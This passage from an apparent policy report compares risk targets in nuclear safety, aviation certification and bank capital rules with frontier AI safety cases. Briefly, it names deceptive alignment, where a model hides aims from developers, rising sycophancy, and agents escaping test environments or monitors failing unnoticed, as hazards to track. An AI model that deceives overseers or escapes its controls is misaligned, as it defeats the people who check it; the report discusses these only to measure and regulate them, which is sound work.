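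Setting a separate limit for each harm still implies an exchange rate between them. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, and a 1 in a million chance of causing a lasting loss of control. If the regulator considers the two limits equally strict, it has in effect judged the loss of control to be as bad as 100 million deaths. HSE describes its own limits as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation that reflects people's values. It also says that there are no agreed weights for adding some kinds of harm, such as the death of a child and the death of an elderly person.

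Most decisions below the limits also depend on an exchange rate between money and lives. HSE regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable almost regardless of the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it usually asks for nothing more. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In construction, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. Most industries therefore operate in the middle range.

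The exchange rate in that zone varies. HSE's chemical guidance multiplies the value of a life by a factor that starts at 1 and rises with the initial risk, perhaps to 10. A company might therefore have to spend £1.65 million to prevent one expected death at a fairly safe site and £16.5 million at a dangerous one. According to the guidance, it is unclear how the factor should rise between 1 and 10.

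### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, and Feakins and colleagues sketch one for a frontier AI system. The top claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. One branch covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend, and another covers help with weapons of mass destruction. Each branch describes controls during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each. Good evidence about weapons cannot fill a gap in the branch on deception, and a critic can challenge one step without replacing the whole assessment.

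Feakins and colleagues nevertheless criticize most of the safety cases that AI safety researchers have proposed. The researchers tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, rely mainly on the decisions they made throughout the design, and use tests as one part of the evidence. One proposed template includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A safety case of this kind can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

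Some AI safety researchers reject the method. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that it makes developers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that it requires only one convincing argument, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk from the start of development until the system's retirement, so testing continues. This answers Bowen and colleagues well but Greenblatt only partly, because a developer that updates its argument for years still has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

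Safety cases also contain exchange rates between hazards, though the tree does not show them. In one example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human feedback to make it less likely to help with weapons. The same training can make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. The person responsible for the risk may accept that side effect. Accepting it may well be sensible, but it means judging that a certain reduction in one hazard is worth a certain increase in another.

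Definitions of catastrophe also imply an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. An influential early framework for AI safety cases counts thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic. If the two are meant to be equally serious, a death is worth roughly $1 million. Anthropic's first policy sets a much higher figure for damage, which implies roughly $100 million per death. Neither document presents its definition as a price on life, and the round numbers were probably not chosen to set one, but the dollar figure determines which economic disasters a safety case has to cover.

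Human extinction creates the opposite problem, because some people would refuse to put any finite price on it. Feakins and colleagues observe that its severity would appear infinite in an ordinary risk assessment. Any chance of it, whether 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, would then give the same infinite risk, and the assessment could not show that a safeguard had helped. They suggest the British rule eases this problem, since a developer may stop reducing a risk once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. To apply the rule, a developer would first have to assign extinction a finite severity, or else set a limit on its probability and justify that limit without relying on a finite severity.

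## Probability targets in nuclear and aviation regulation

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used limits on the probability of disaster for decades. U.S. nuclear regulators treat a calculated frequency of reactor damage as one consideration among several. Aviation regulators go further and ask manufacturers to show that each failure that could destroy an airliner would occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

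### Event trees and fault trees

Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that badly damage a reactor's fuel. Such accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from a plant's own history, so analysts calculate it from the failure rates of parts, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of grid power, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from one system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it, and so gives the probability for a branch of the event tree.

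Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years. It has to keep cooling the fuel, which stays hot after the reactor shuts down, so it has two emergency diesel generators. Each fails to start 3 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.09 per cent of the time. A shared cause, such as the same maintenance mistake on both, adds 0.11 per cent, for a total of 0.2 per cent. If operators then have a 90 per cent chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

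0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year

or once in 100,000 years. The core damage frequency is the sum over all such sequences. An analyst who forgot the shared cause would get once in about 220,000 years. One who forgot a whole sequence would also get a lower total, and nothing in the total would reveal the mistake.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Early attempts at such a calculation failed. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400*, a history of the subject, that statisticians at General Electric tried in 1953 but could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail. In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the yearly probability of a catastrophic accident at between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup>, a range too wide and too optimistic for the government to use.

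In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. According to the American Nuclear Society, the regulator Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The work took three years and 60 people. By the time they finished, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulating reactors.

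In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. They expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant, and put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year. They gave the uncertainty in their accident probabilities as a factor of 5 either way. They acknowledged that they could not prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

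After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. The data were sparse, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study team had not adequately covered failures with a shared cause. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study team had concluded.

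Other weaknesses made the estimate too high. The team had given operators little credit for improvising, although operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama improvised to shut the reactors down safely in 1975, when a fire damaged more than 1,600 cables.

Defenders of the study disputed the size of the problem. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, and at most 4 times too low. But it agreed with the study's critics that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were off by a factor of 13.

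Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, had a more basic doubt about whether the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. By 1975, American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the 3/*n* rule, that record supports only a rate below about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. The much lower estimate of 1 in 20,000 depended on the model.

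The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to decide where to direct research and inspection. The NRC agreed. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement saying that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Staff could still use its estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account.

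Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and cooling water slowly escaped. Engineers had worried mainly about large pipe breaks until Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered more, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen the particular sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. But the study had correctly identified small leaks as a risk that needed more attention, although the NRC had just rejected its overall risk estimate.

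### The safety goals of 1986

After the accident, the NRC set out to define how safe a plant should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, follows the numbers through several drafts. A trial policy in 1983 included a limit of one large core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The final policy of 1986 dropped it and kept two goals about deaths:

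- For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of their cancer risk from all other causes.

The Reactor Safety Study put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, so the first goal would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million.

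These goals are hard to apply because analysts have to model the reactor accident, the weather and the effects on people downwind. In 1990 the commission therefore brought back the simpler figure, calling a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. In the same decision, it said risk assessment results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

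Another substitute worked less well. The 1986 policy proposed that a large release of radioactivity should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". The staff spent years trying to define it and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals it stood for. A proxy can be too strict as well as too lax, and the staff discovered the mismatch only by calculating both the limit and the goals.

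### Counting real accidents

Shortly after 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 15,000 reactor-years. A benchmark rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years implies 1.5 expected accidents over that period. Whether the actual record is worse depends on what counts as an accident.

| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the benchmark rate |
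|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 19% |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 2% |
| The first three, plus fuel damage in smaller and earlier power reactors | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.02% |

The last column assumes that the events are independent. This makes the second row misleading, because one tsunami caused three of the five events. The first row is compatible with the benchmark, but the third is not.

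Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, and warned that more than one could happen worldwide within a decade. They had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents. The choice of list determined whether the industry seemed to be learning from its mistakes.

Analysts have also defined core damage in different ways. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) lists several definitions, from water falling to a given level in the reactor to large amounts of fuel melting. Published estimates of core damage frequency based on the world's accident record range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, a factor of 20.

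Siu and colleagues, who worked at the NRC, object that a world average hides large differences between reactors. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no American utility used. But American experience alone is too limited to give a precise rate, since one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. Worldwide, about 400 reactors have run for the 15 years since Fukushima without another core-damage accident. There was a 20 per cent chance of that even at Rose and Sweeting's rate, so it does not show that the true rate is lower.

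### What the models left out at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started as designed. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which had defences for a wave of about 6 metres. The flooding disabled nearly all the generators, along with switchgear and batteries, and the cores of three reactors melted.

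In the generator example above, a tsunami like this raises the chance that both generators fail from 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and operators would be unlikely to restore power in time. If such a wave comes once in 1,000 years, it alone puts the core damage frequency at about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the American benchmark, however reliable the generators are at other times.

The failure at Fukushima lay in what the plant's owner and its regulator chose to treat as credible. Analysts could have included a tsunami in an event tree, and loss of all power had been a known danger since the Reactor Safety Study. In 2008 the owner's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company treated the result as hypothetical and asked for more study. Japan's parliamentary inquiry later called the disaster man-made.

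A frequency per reactor also gives little information about the chance of several reactors failing together. An explosion at one Fukushima reactor damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to save a neighbouring reactor. Officials feared that a pool of used fuel at a fourth reactor would run dry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had criticised risk studies for leaving out such pools and assuming that workers make fewer mistakes than operating records show.

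Radiation killed few people, if any, in the short term, so the accident would look mild by the NRC's first safety goal. But it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* argues that financial losses, damaged infrastructure and social disruption are the real consequences of core damage, and that regulators should quantify them. In 1980, the NRC's advisers had discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but proposed no limit on such losses.

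### What the calculations improved

The calculations were much more useful for finding weaknesses. Regulators had based their rules on a list of "credible" accidents, and risk analysts showed that losing both the grid and the backup generators deserved more attention than it had received. Siu and colleagues credit the calculations with leading to a 1988 rule that every American plant must be able to cool its core for a set time without any alternating current. A French study then found that core damage could be about as likely during shutdown, which analysts had hardly examined, as at full power.

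The NRC also uses the models to plan inspections and decide how serious a defect is. After an incident, staff calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. The NRC generally sends a larger inspection team when that probability is higher. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 3, the agency might send too small a team, but it wouldn't declare a plant safe on the basis of that estimate.

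Some results led to looser rules. The NRC relaxed some hydrogen-control requirements after analysts found that they would do little good in the accidents that mattered most. This is a legitimate use, since the money saved on a useless precaution can go to a better one. But it makes omissions in the model more dangerous, because analysts who leave out an accident may also recommend removing the equipment that would have stopped it.

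### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure or mistaken assumption leads to disaster. For a reactor, the layers include systems that prevent core damage, a containment building to hold in radioactivity, and plans for evacuation. Under its guidance for changes to a plant, the NRC considers the change in risk together with defence in depth, safety margins, compliance with existing rules and later monitoring. The guidance, as summarised in course notes by Kadak (2008), calls for a reasonable balance among preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences.

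Suppose plant A has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and its containment fails in a tenth of these accidents. Plant B has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, but its containment always fails. Each plant would release radioactivity once in 100,000 years on average, so a limit on release frequency alone would not distinguish between them. Now suppose the analysts missed a route to core damage that adds 1 in 10,000 per year at each plant. If A's containment works as well in the new accidents, A's release frequency doubles to 1 in 50,000 per year, while B's rises elevenfold to about 1 in 9,000.

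The NRC's advisers supported separate objectives of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 10 for containment failure because they wanted to avoid a plant with excellent protection for its core and a poor containment.

Regulators had other reasons not to decide by the number alone. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. The advisers also wanted an objective for how well a plant is run, which they considered essential, but the models dealt mainly with plant design and nobody had a good way to quantify the quality of operation.

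### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit comes from a short calculation in the guidance for certifying large aircraft. The European text, *AMJ 25.1309*, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, and new designs should do no worse. But nobody could check a total like that until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft together. The authors therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent safe flight and landing, and divided the total equally:

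10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different figure, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, which regulators then tightened to one per 10 million. Either way, the result is a rounded convention. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at the limit, would have three times the intended total and still comply. But the equal division lets the team designing the brakes check its own work without waiting for the team designing the rudder.

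The limit applies only to failures that engineers classify as catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows less serious failures to be more frequent.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or minor injuries | 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a few deaths or serious injuries | 10<sup>-7</sup> |
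| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10<sup>-9</sup> |

Aviation rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure, whatever the calculated probability. This rule is aviation's version of defence in depth, and it protects against errors in the calculation, such as wrongly assuming that redundant parts fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that calculations about redundancy predict its effects imperfectly in practice. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia and all four engines stopped, though the crew managed to restart them. If each engine independently failed once in 100,000 hours, all four would fail in the same hour once in 10<sup>20</sup> hours.

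### How Boeing classified the 737 MAX software

MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Indonesian investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assessment of this failure. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow an existing procedure. That classification made the probability limit 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic failure, and the rule against single failures did not apply.

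Suppose a sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 hours, which just meets the limit for a major failure. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 12 such readings a year. If the sensor just met the limit for a catastrophic failure instead, the fleet would have about one every 800 years.

Boeing had used a simulator to test its assumption about pilots, moving the tail surface as MCAS would. But it had not simulated the broken sensor, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation, and had described the result as catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation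 authorities found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. The estimated risk was high enough to warrant urgent action, but no rule required the FAA to ground the fleet because of it.

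The billion-hour limit thus depends on a judgment engineers make before they calculate anything. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to prefer the milder class, since it can remove the need for a second sensor or extra pilot training. Outsiders who check only the arithmetic would not notice a wrong classification.

### Why airliners became so reliable

Flying has nevertheless become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The limit may have helped, but so did better engines, training, air traffic control and warning systems, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

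The sociologist John Downer doubts that engineers could have made jetliners so reliable by calculation. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that tests and models never perfectly reproduce the real world, so even the most rigorous assessment can miss errors. By that reasoning, nobody should be able to build a machine as reliable as a jetliner and know in advance that it is. He thinks jetliners are an exception because of service experience and slow design change. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, investigators study the failures, and manufacturers correct them and carry most of the design over to the next model.

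*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) contrasts this with nuclear power. Aviation accumulates operating experience much faster relative to its target. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that an aircraft type meets the overall target of 10<sup>-7</sup> per flight hour takes about 30 million flight hours without a serious accident caused by its systems. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each does that in two years. Showing that reactors meet a target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year takes 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's 400 reactors would need 75 years to reach that total, and they do not share a design.

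The MAX is compatible with Downer's argument. Although it was a revision of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, MCAS was new to the 737, so the long record of earlier models contained no evidence about it. A stable design helps only with the parts that stay the same. Gaining service experience also puts passengers at risk, because the aircraft have to carry them while people are still learning. With a reactor, or any technology whose first serious failure could be enormous, that risk may be unacceptable.

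### Which of these supports exist for AI

AI developers have plenty of data on small failures. They can measure how often a model makes things up or refuses a harmless request across millions of conversations a day, and European law requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. They have no comparable record of catastrophes, and they cannot estimate the risk from component data as reactor engineers do. Unlike a pump's failure rate, which carries over from one plant to another, a model's rate of refusing to help with a weapon does not carry over to new attackers. Deliberate misuse is also more like sabotage, which the NRC left out of its goals, than like a generator failure.

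AI lacks stable designs more than it lacks the other conditions that support probability targets in nuclear and aviation regulation. Developers replace their leading models within months, often changing the training data, safeguards and tools at the same time, so little experience with one model applies to the next beyond things like known methods of attack.

Independent oversight of AI is partial. The European Commission has legal powers over the largest models, and METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face within weeks, but it cannot compel a company to hand over evidence. Air accident investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, and they are usually separate from the regulator, so they can criticise it too.

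AI developers also mostly lack agreed definitions. An international convention defines an aircraft accident by death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft, and flight hours are easy to count. AI developers do not agree on how many deaths make a catastrophe, or on whether to count failures per model, per conversation or per hour of an agent's work. Such choices can greatly change the measured risk. For reactors, the choice of what to count changed the apparent accident rate by more than a factor of two over the same number of reactor-years.

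The NRC's accident precursor programme may be the most useful practice to copy. Its staff rank each year's events by how close they came to core damage. An AI version could cover agents that escape a test environment, monitors that stop working unnoticed, and safeguards that attackers defeat. Nobody could yet calculate how likely each event was to end in catastrophe, but a shared definition and a duty to report would let outsiders count such events. A rising count could then trigger an investigation before anyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe.

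## Capital ratios for banks and emission limits for cars

Banks and carmakers profit when the figures they calculate about themselves look good. Researchers can see how this changes the figures by comparing them with what happened later. Hundreds of banks failed after 2007, and drivers know how much fuel their cars use.

### How a capital ratio works

A bank funds the loans it makes and the bonds it buys partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which comes mainly from shareholders. Losses reduce the capital first. A bank with assets of 1,000 and capital of 48 can lose 48 before it owes more than it owns.

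The leverage ratio, here 4.8 per cent, is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted capital ratio divides the same capital by a smaller total, in which supposedly safer assets count for less.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount | After reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Company loans | 400 | 100% | 400 | 240 |
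| Total | 1,000 | | 600 | 440 |

The risk-weighted ratio is 48/600, or 8 per cent, which was the minimum under the first international rules. Suppose that new rules let the bank use credit ratings, and that half of its company loans qualify for a weight of 20 per cent. Those loans, worth 200, then count as 40, so the risk-weighted total falls from 600 to 440 and the ratio rises to 10.9 per cent.

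The same borrowers still owe the same money, and a loss of 48 would still use up all the capital. If the ratings are right, the new ratio describes the bank better than the old one did. If they are wrong, the bank only looks safer, and it may become less safe, because it could sell 12.8 of government bonds, pay the money to its shareholders and still have a ratio of 8 per cent. Its leverage ratio would then fall to 3.6 per cent.

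Banks could also gain by moving assets between two sets of rules, one for assets they planned to trade and one for assets they planned to keep. Which rules applied depended largely on the bank's own stated intention. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* called this criterion subjective and difficult to police.

### From Basel I to the banks' own models

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, agreed the first international capital rules, known as Basel I, in 1988. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England described how the rules have grown in a 2012 speech. Basel I had 30 pages and five risk weights, and bankers could work out their bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. The committee meant it as a backstop to the banks' own judgment of risk.

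The weights were so crude that a loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to a solid one, so a bank could take more risk without holding more capital. In 1996 the committee let banks use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses. Basel II, a 347-page agreement reached in 2004, extended this to loans. It set lower capital requirements for banks that used models, to reward them for improving their risk management.

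A large bank's capital calculation grew from a handful of steps to several million. Haldane and Madouros note that a typical credit model relied on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis, and that a market model might use less than five years.

The financial crisis showed that a bank could report a good risk-weighted ratio while holding little capital relative to its total assets. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, notes that many banks had borrowed excessively while reporting strong risk-weighted ratios. The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent at the end of 2006, or about 59 francs of assets for every franc of capital, and later needed a rescue. The crisis was not a clean test of Basel II's new credit models, however, because it began before most banks had much experience with the rules.

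### One portfolio, seventeen answers

After the crisis, supervisors asked banks to run their models on identical imaginary portfolios, so any difference in the results had to come from the models or the local rules.

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) covered 15 banks and simple trading positions. About a quarter of the variation in required capital between banks came from multipliers that national supervisors applied to the banks' results. The committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) covered 17 banks and added more complex positions. For the broadest portfolio, required capital ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, and the range stayed the same when the committee gave every bank the same multiplier.

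Much of the spread came from choices that a bank could defend, such as how many years of market data to use. When the committee removed the differences in three such choices, the variation in one main risk measure fell by about a third. The rest came from banks calculating different profits and losses for the same positions.

The results for loans were more encouraging. Thirty-two banks assessed the same borrowers for the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. Because capital requirements depend on the level of risk, this disagreement could move a capital ratio of 10 per cent to 8 or 12 per cent for some outliers, although most banks fell within a narrower range.

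These exercises show how far results could differ, but not that banks chose their models to get low results. The Basel Committee even wanted some diversity, since banks with identical models might all sell the same assets at once. Mariathasan and Merrouche, whom Yang cites, provide better evidence of bias. They found that reported risk fell when banks adopted their own models, and that it fell most at banks with little capital. Some decline was to be expected, because Basel II rewarded the use of models. The larger decline at banks with little capital is harder to explain without bias, since those banks had the most to gain from a low figure.

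In 2021 the European Central Bank (ECB) reported that its review of large banks' models had found more than 5,000 faults for the banks to correct. Risk-weighted assets under the models it examined rose by 12 per cent, or about €275 billion, which the ECB calculated had lowered the banks' main capital ratio by about 0.7 percentage points. The ECB still let banks use their models once they had fixed the faults.

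Repeated comparison seems to have helped. In April 2025 the EBA, the European Union's banking authority, reported that the spread of results for trading risk was still shrinking, while the spread for loans was stable. In its next annual exercise, the authority found that consistency had improved further.

### A crude ratio as a predictor of failure

Haldane and Madouros tested whether the leverage ratio, which gives every asset the same weight, would have predicted the failures better than risk-weighted ratios. They studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Thirty-seven of these later failed, counting those that needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly.

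Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to 116 banks in 25 countries, including 42 banks that failed. Their paper, *Taking uncertainty seriously*, began as a Bank of England paper in 2014. For each ratio, they looked for the cut-off that best separated failed banks from surviving ones. The last column shows the share of failed banks that fell below the cut-off, minus the share of surviving banks that did.

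| | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Difference at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | 39 points |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | about 22 points |

The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15 per cent. It flagged 74 per cent of the banks that failed and 35 per cent of those that survived. UBS was far below this cut-off, but the American bank Wachovia, which had large holdings of risky mortgages, failed despite a ratio of 5.6 per cent.

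The second study does not independently confirm the first, because Haldane and Madouros had presented early results from the same research. Aikman and colleagues also chose their cut-offs after seeing which banks failed. The risk-weighted ratios in their data followed Basel I, so the comparison shows that ratios with five crude risk weights did worse than ratios with none, but not how well the banks' own credit models under Basel II would have done.

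The result also reverses for smaller banks. Haldane and Madouros examined about 8,500 American banks, mostly small regional ones, of which 442 failed. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure, but the leverage ratio was not. They suggest that because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, they may have moved towards riskier assets, which would have made the ratio less informative, an example of the Goodhart effect. Alternatively, they suggest that risk weights may work better for banks with simple loans.

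Yang's study supports the second explanation, at least in part. It covers 417 American bank failures from 2008 to 2012. All the banks in it faced the leverage requirement, yet the leverage ratio still predicted failures better than the risk-weighted ratio among large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones. Earlier research on American banks was inconsistent. A study of failures around 1990 found the two ratios equally good up to two years ahead and the risk-weighted ratio better beyond that. Another study, covering 1992 to 2012, found the leverage ratio slightly better.

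A simple measure has an advantage when data are scarce. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of 100 American banks, then used it to predict failures among other banks. The model did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With samples of 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and government debt a bank held.

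Even the better predictor may be good enough only to decide which banks to inspect, not which to close. In a group of 1,000 banks of which 50 will fail, the 4.15 per cent cut-off would flag about 37 of the failures and 332 of the survivors, if it worked as well as it did in the study, so only one flagged bank in ten would fail.

### Why Basel III kept both ratios

Basel III, which the committee agreed in 2010, kept the risk-weighted capital ratio and added the first international leverage ratio. Each covers a weakness of the other. A leverage ratio alone would require as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a failing company, which would encourage banks to buy riskier assets. A risk-weighted ratio alone depends on weights that may be wrong.

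Before extra buffers, a bank must hold capital of at least 3 per cent of its total assets (the leverage ratio) and at least 6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, with the same kind of capital counting towards both. The leverage ratio is therefore stricter whenever the average risk weight is below 50 per cent. The bank in the table needed capital of 36 before it reclassified its loans. Afterwards, the risk-weighted rule requires only 26.4, but the leverage rule requires 30, so further cuts in its risk weights would not reduce the capital it needs. Some economists also say that a floor of this kind makes banks more willing to report their risks honestly.

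Haldane and Madouros thought the committee had set the minimum leverage ratio too low. A 3 per cent minimum lets a bank hold assets worth 33 times its capital, but the largest banks would have needed more than 7 per cent to get through the crisis. They also wanted the leverage ratio to rank at least equally with the risk-weighted one. *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?* (Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont, 2023) also concludes, from American data for 2000 to 2018, that the Basel III minimums are too low.

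The committee added a second backstop in the final version of Basel III, published in 2017. A bank's models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. In *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk*, Trapanese describes the final accord as a step back towards simplicity. Simulations by Aikman and colleagues support such floors. When the researchers set a minimum for the default rates a model could assume, losses on the riskiest loans exceeded the bank's capital about a third less often.

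A backstop has to be independent of the calculation it backs up. In the exercise with 17 banks, the floor for one type of complex product relied on the banks' own estimates, and it varied more from bank to bank than any of the models did.

The committee also replaced value at risk with expected shortfall for trading losses, mainly because value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond its cut-off. The final standard averages the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, while the old one used the loss that a bank would exceed 1 per cent of the time. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. If extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts, expected shortfall is higher. The same reform set several modelling choices that banks had previously made for themselves. Supervisors still use value at risk to check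 models against real trading results, because they can count the days on which losses exceeded it.

Banks can game simple ratios too. Before its collapse in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of a quarter. This lowered its reported ratio of assets to capital from 13.9 to 12.1, according to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. Lehman could time the move because it knew the reporting date in advance. American legislators had addressed the same trick in 1869 by requiring banks to report their accounts on surprise dates.

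### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

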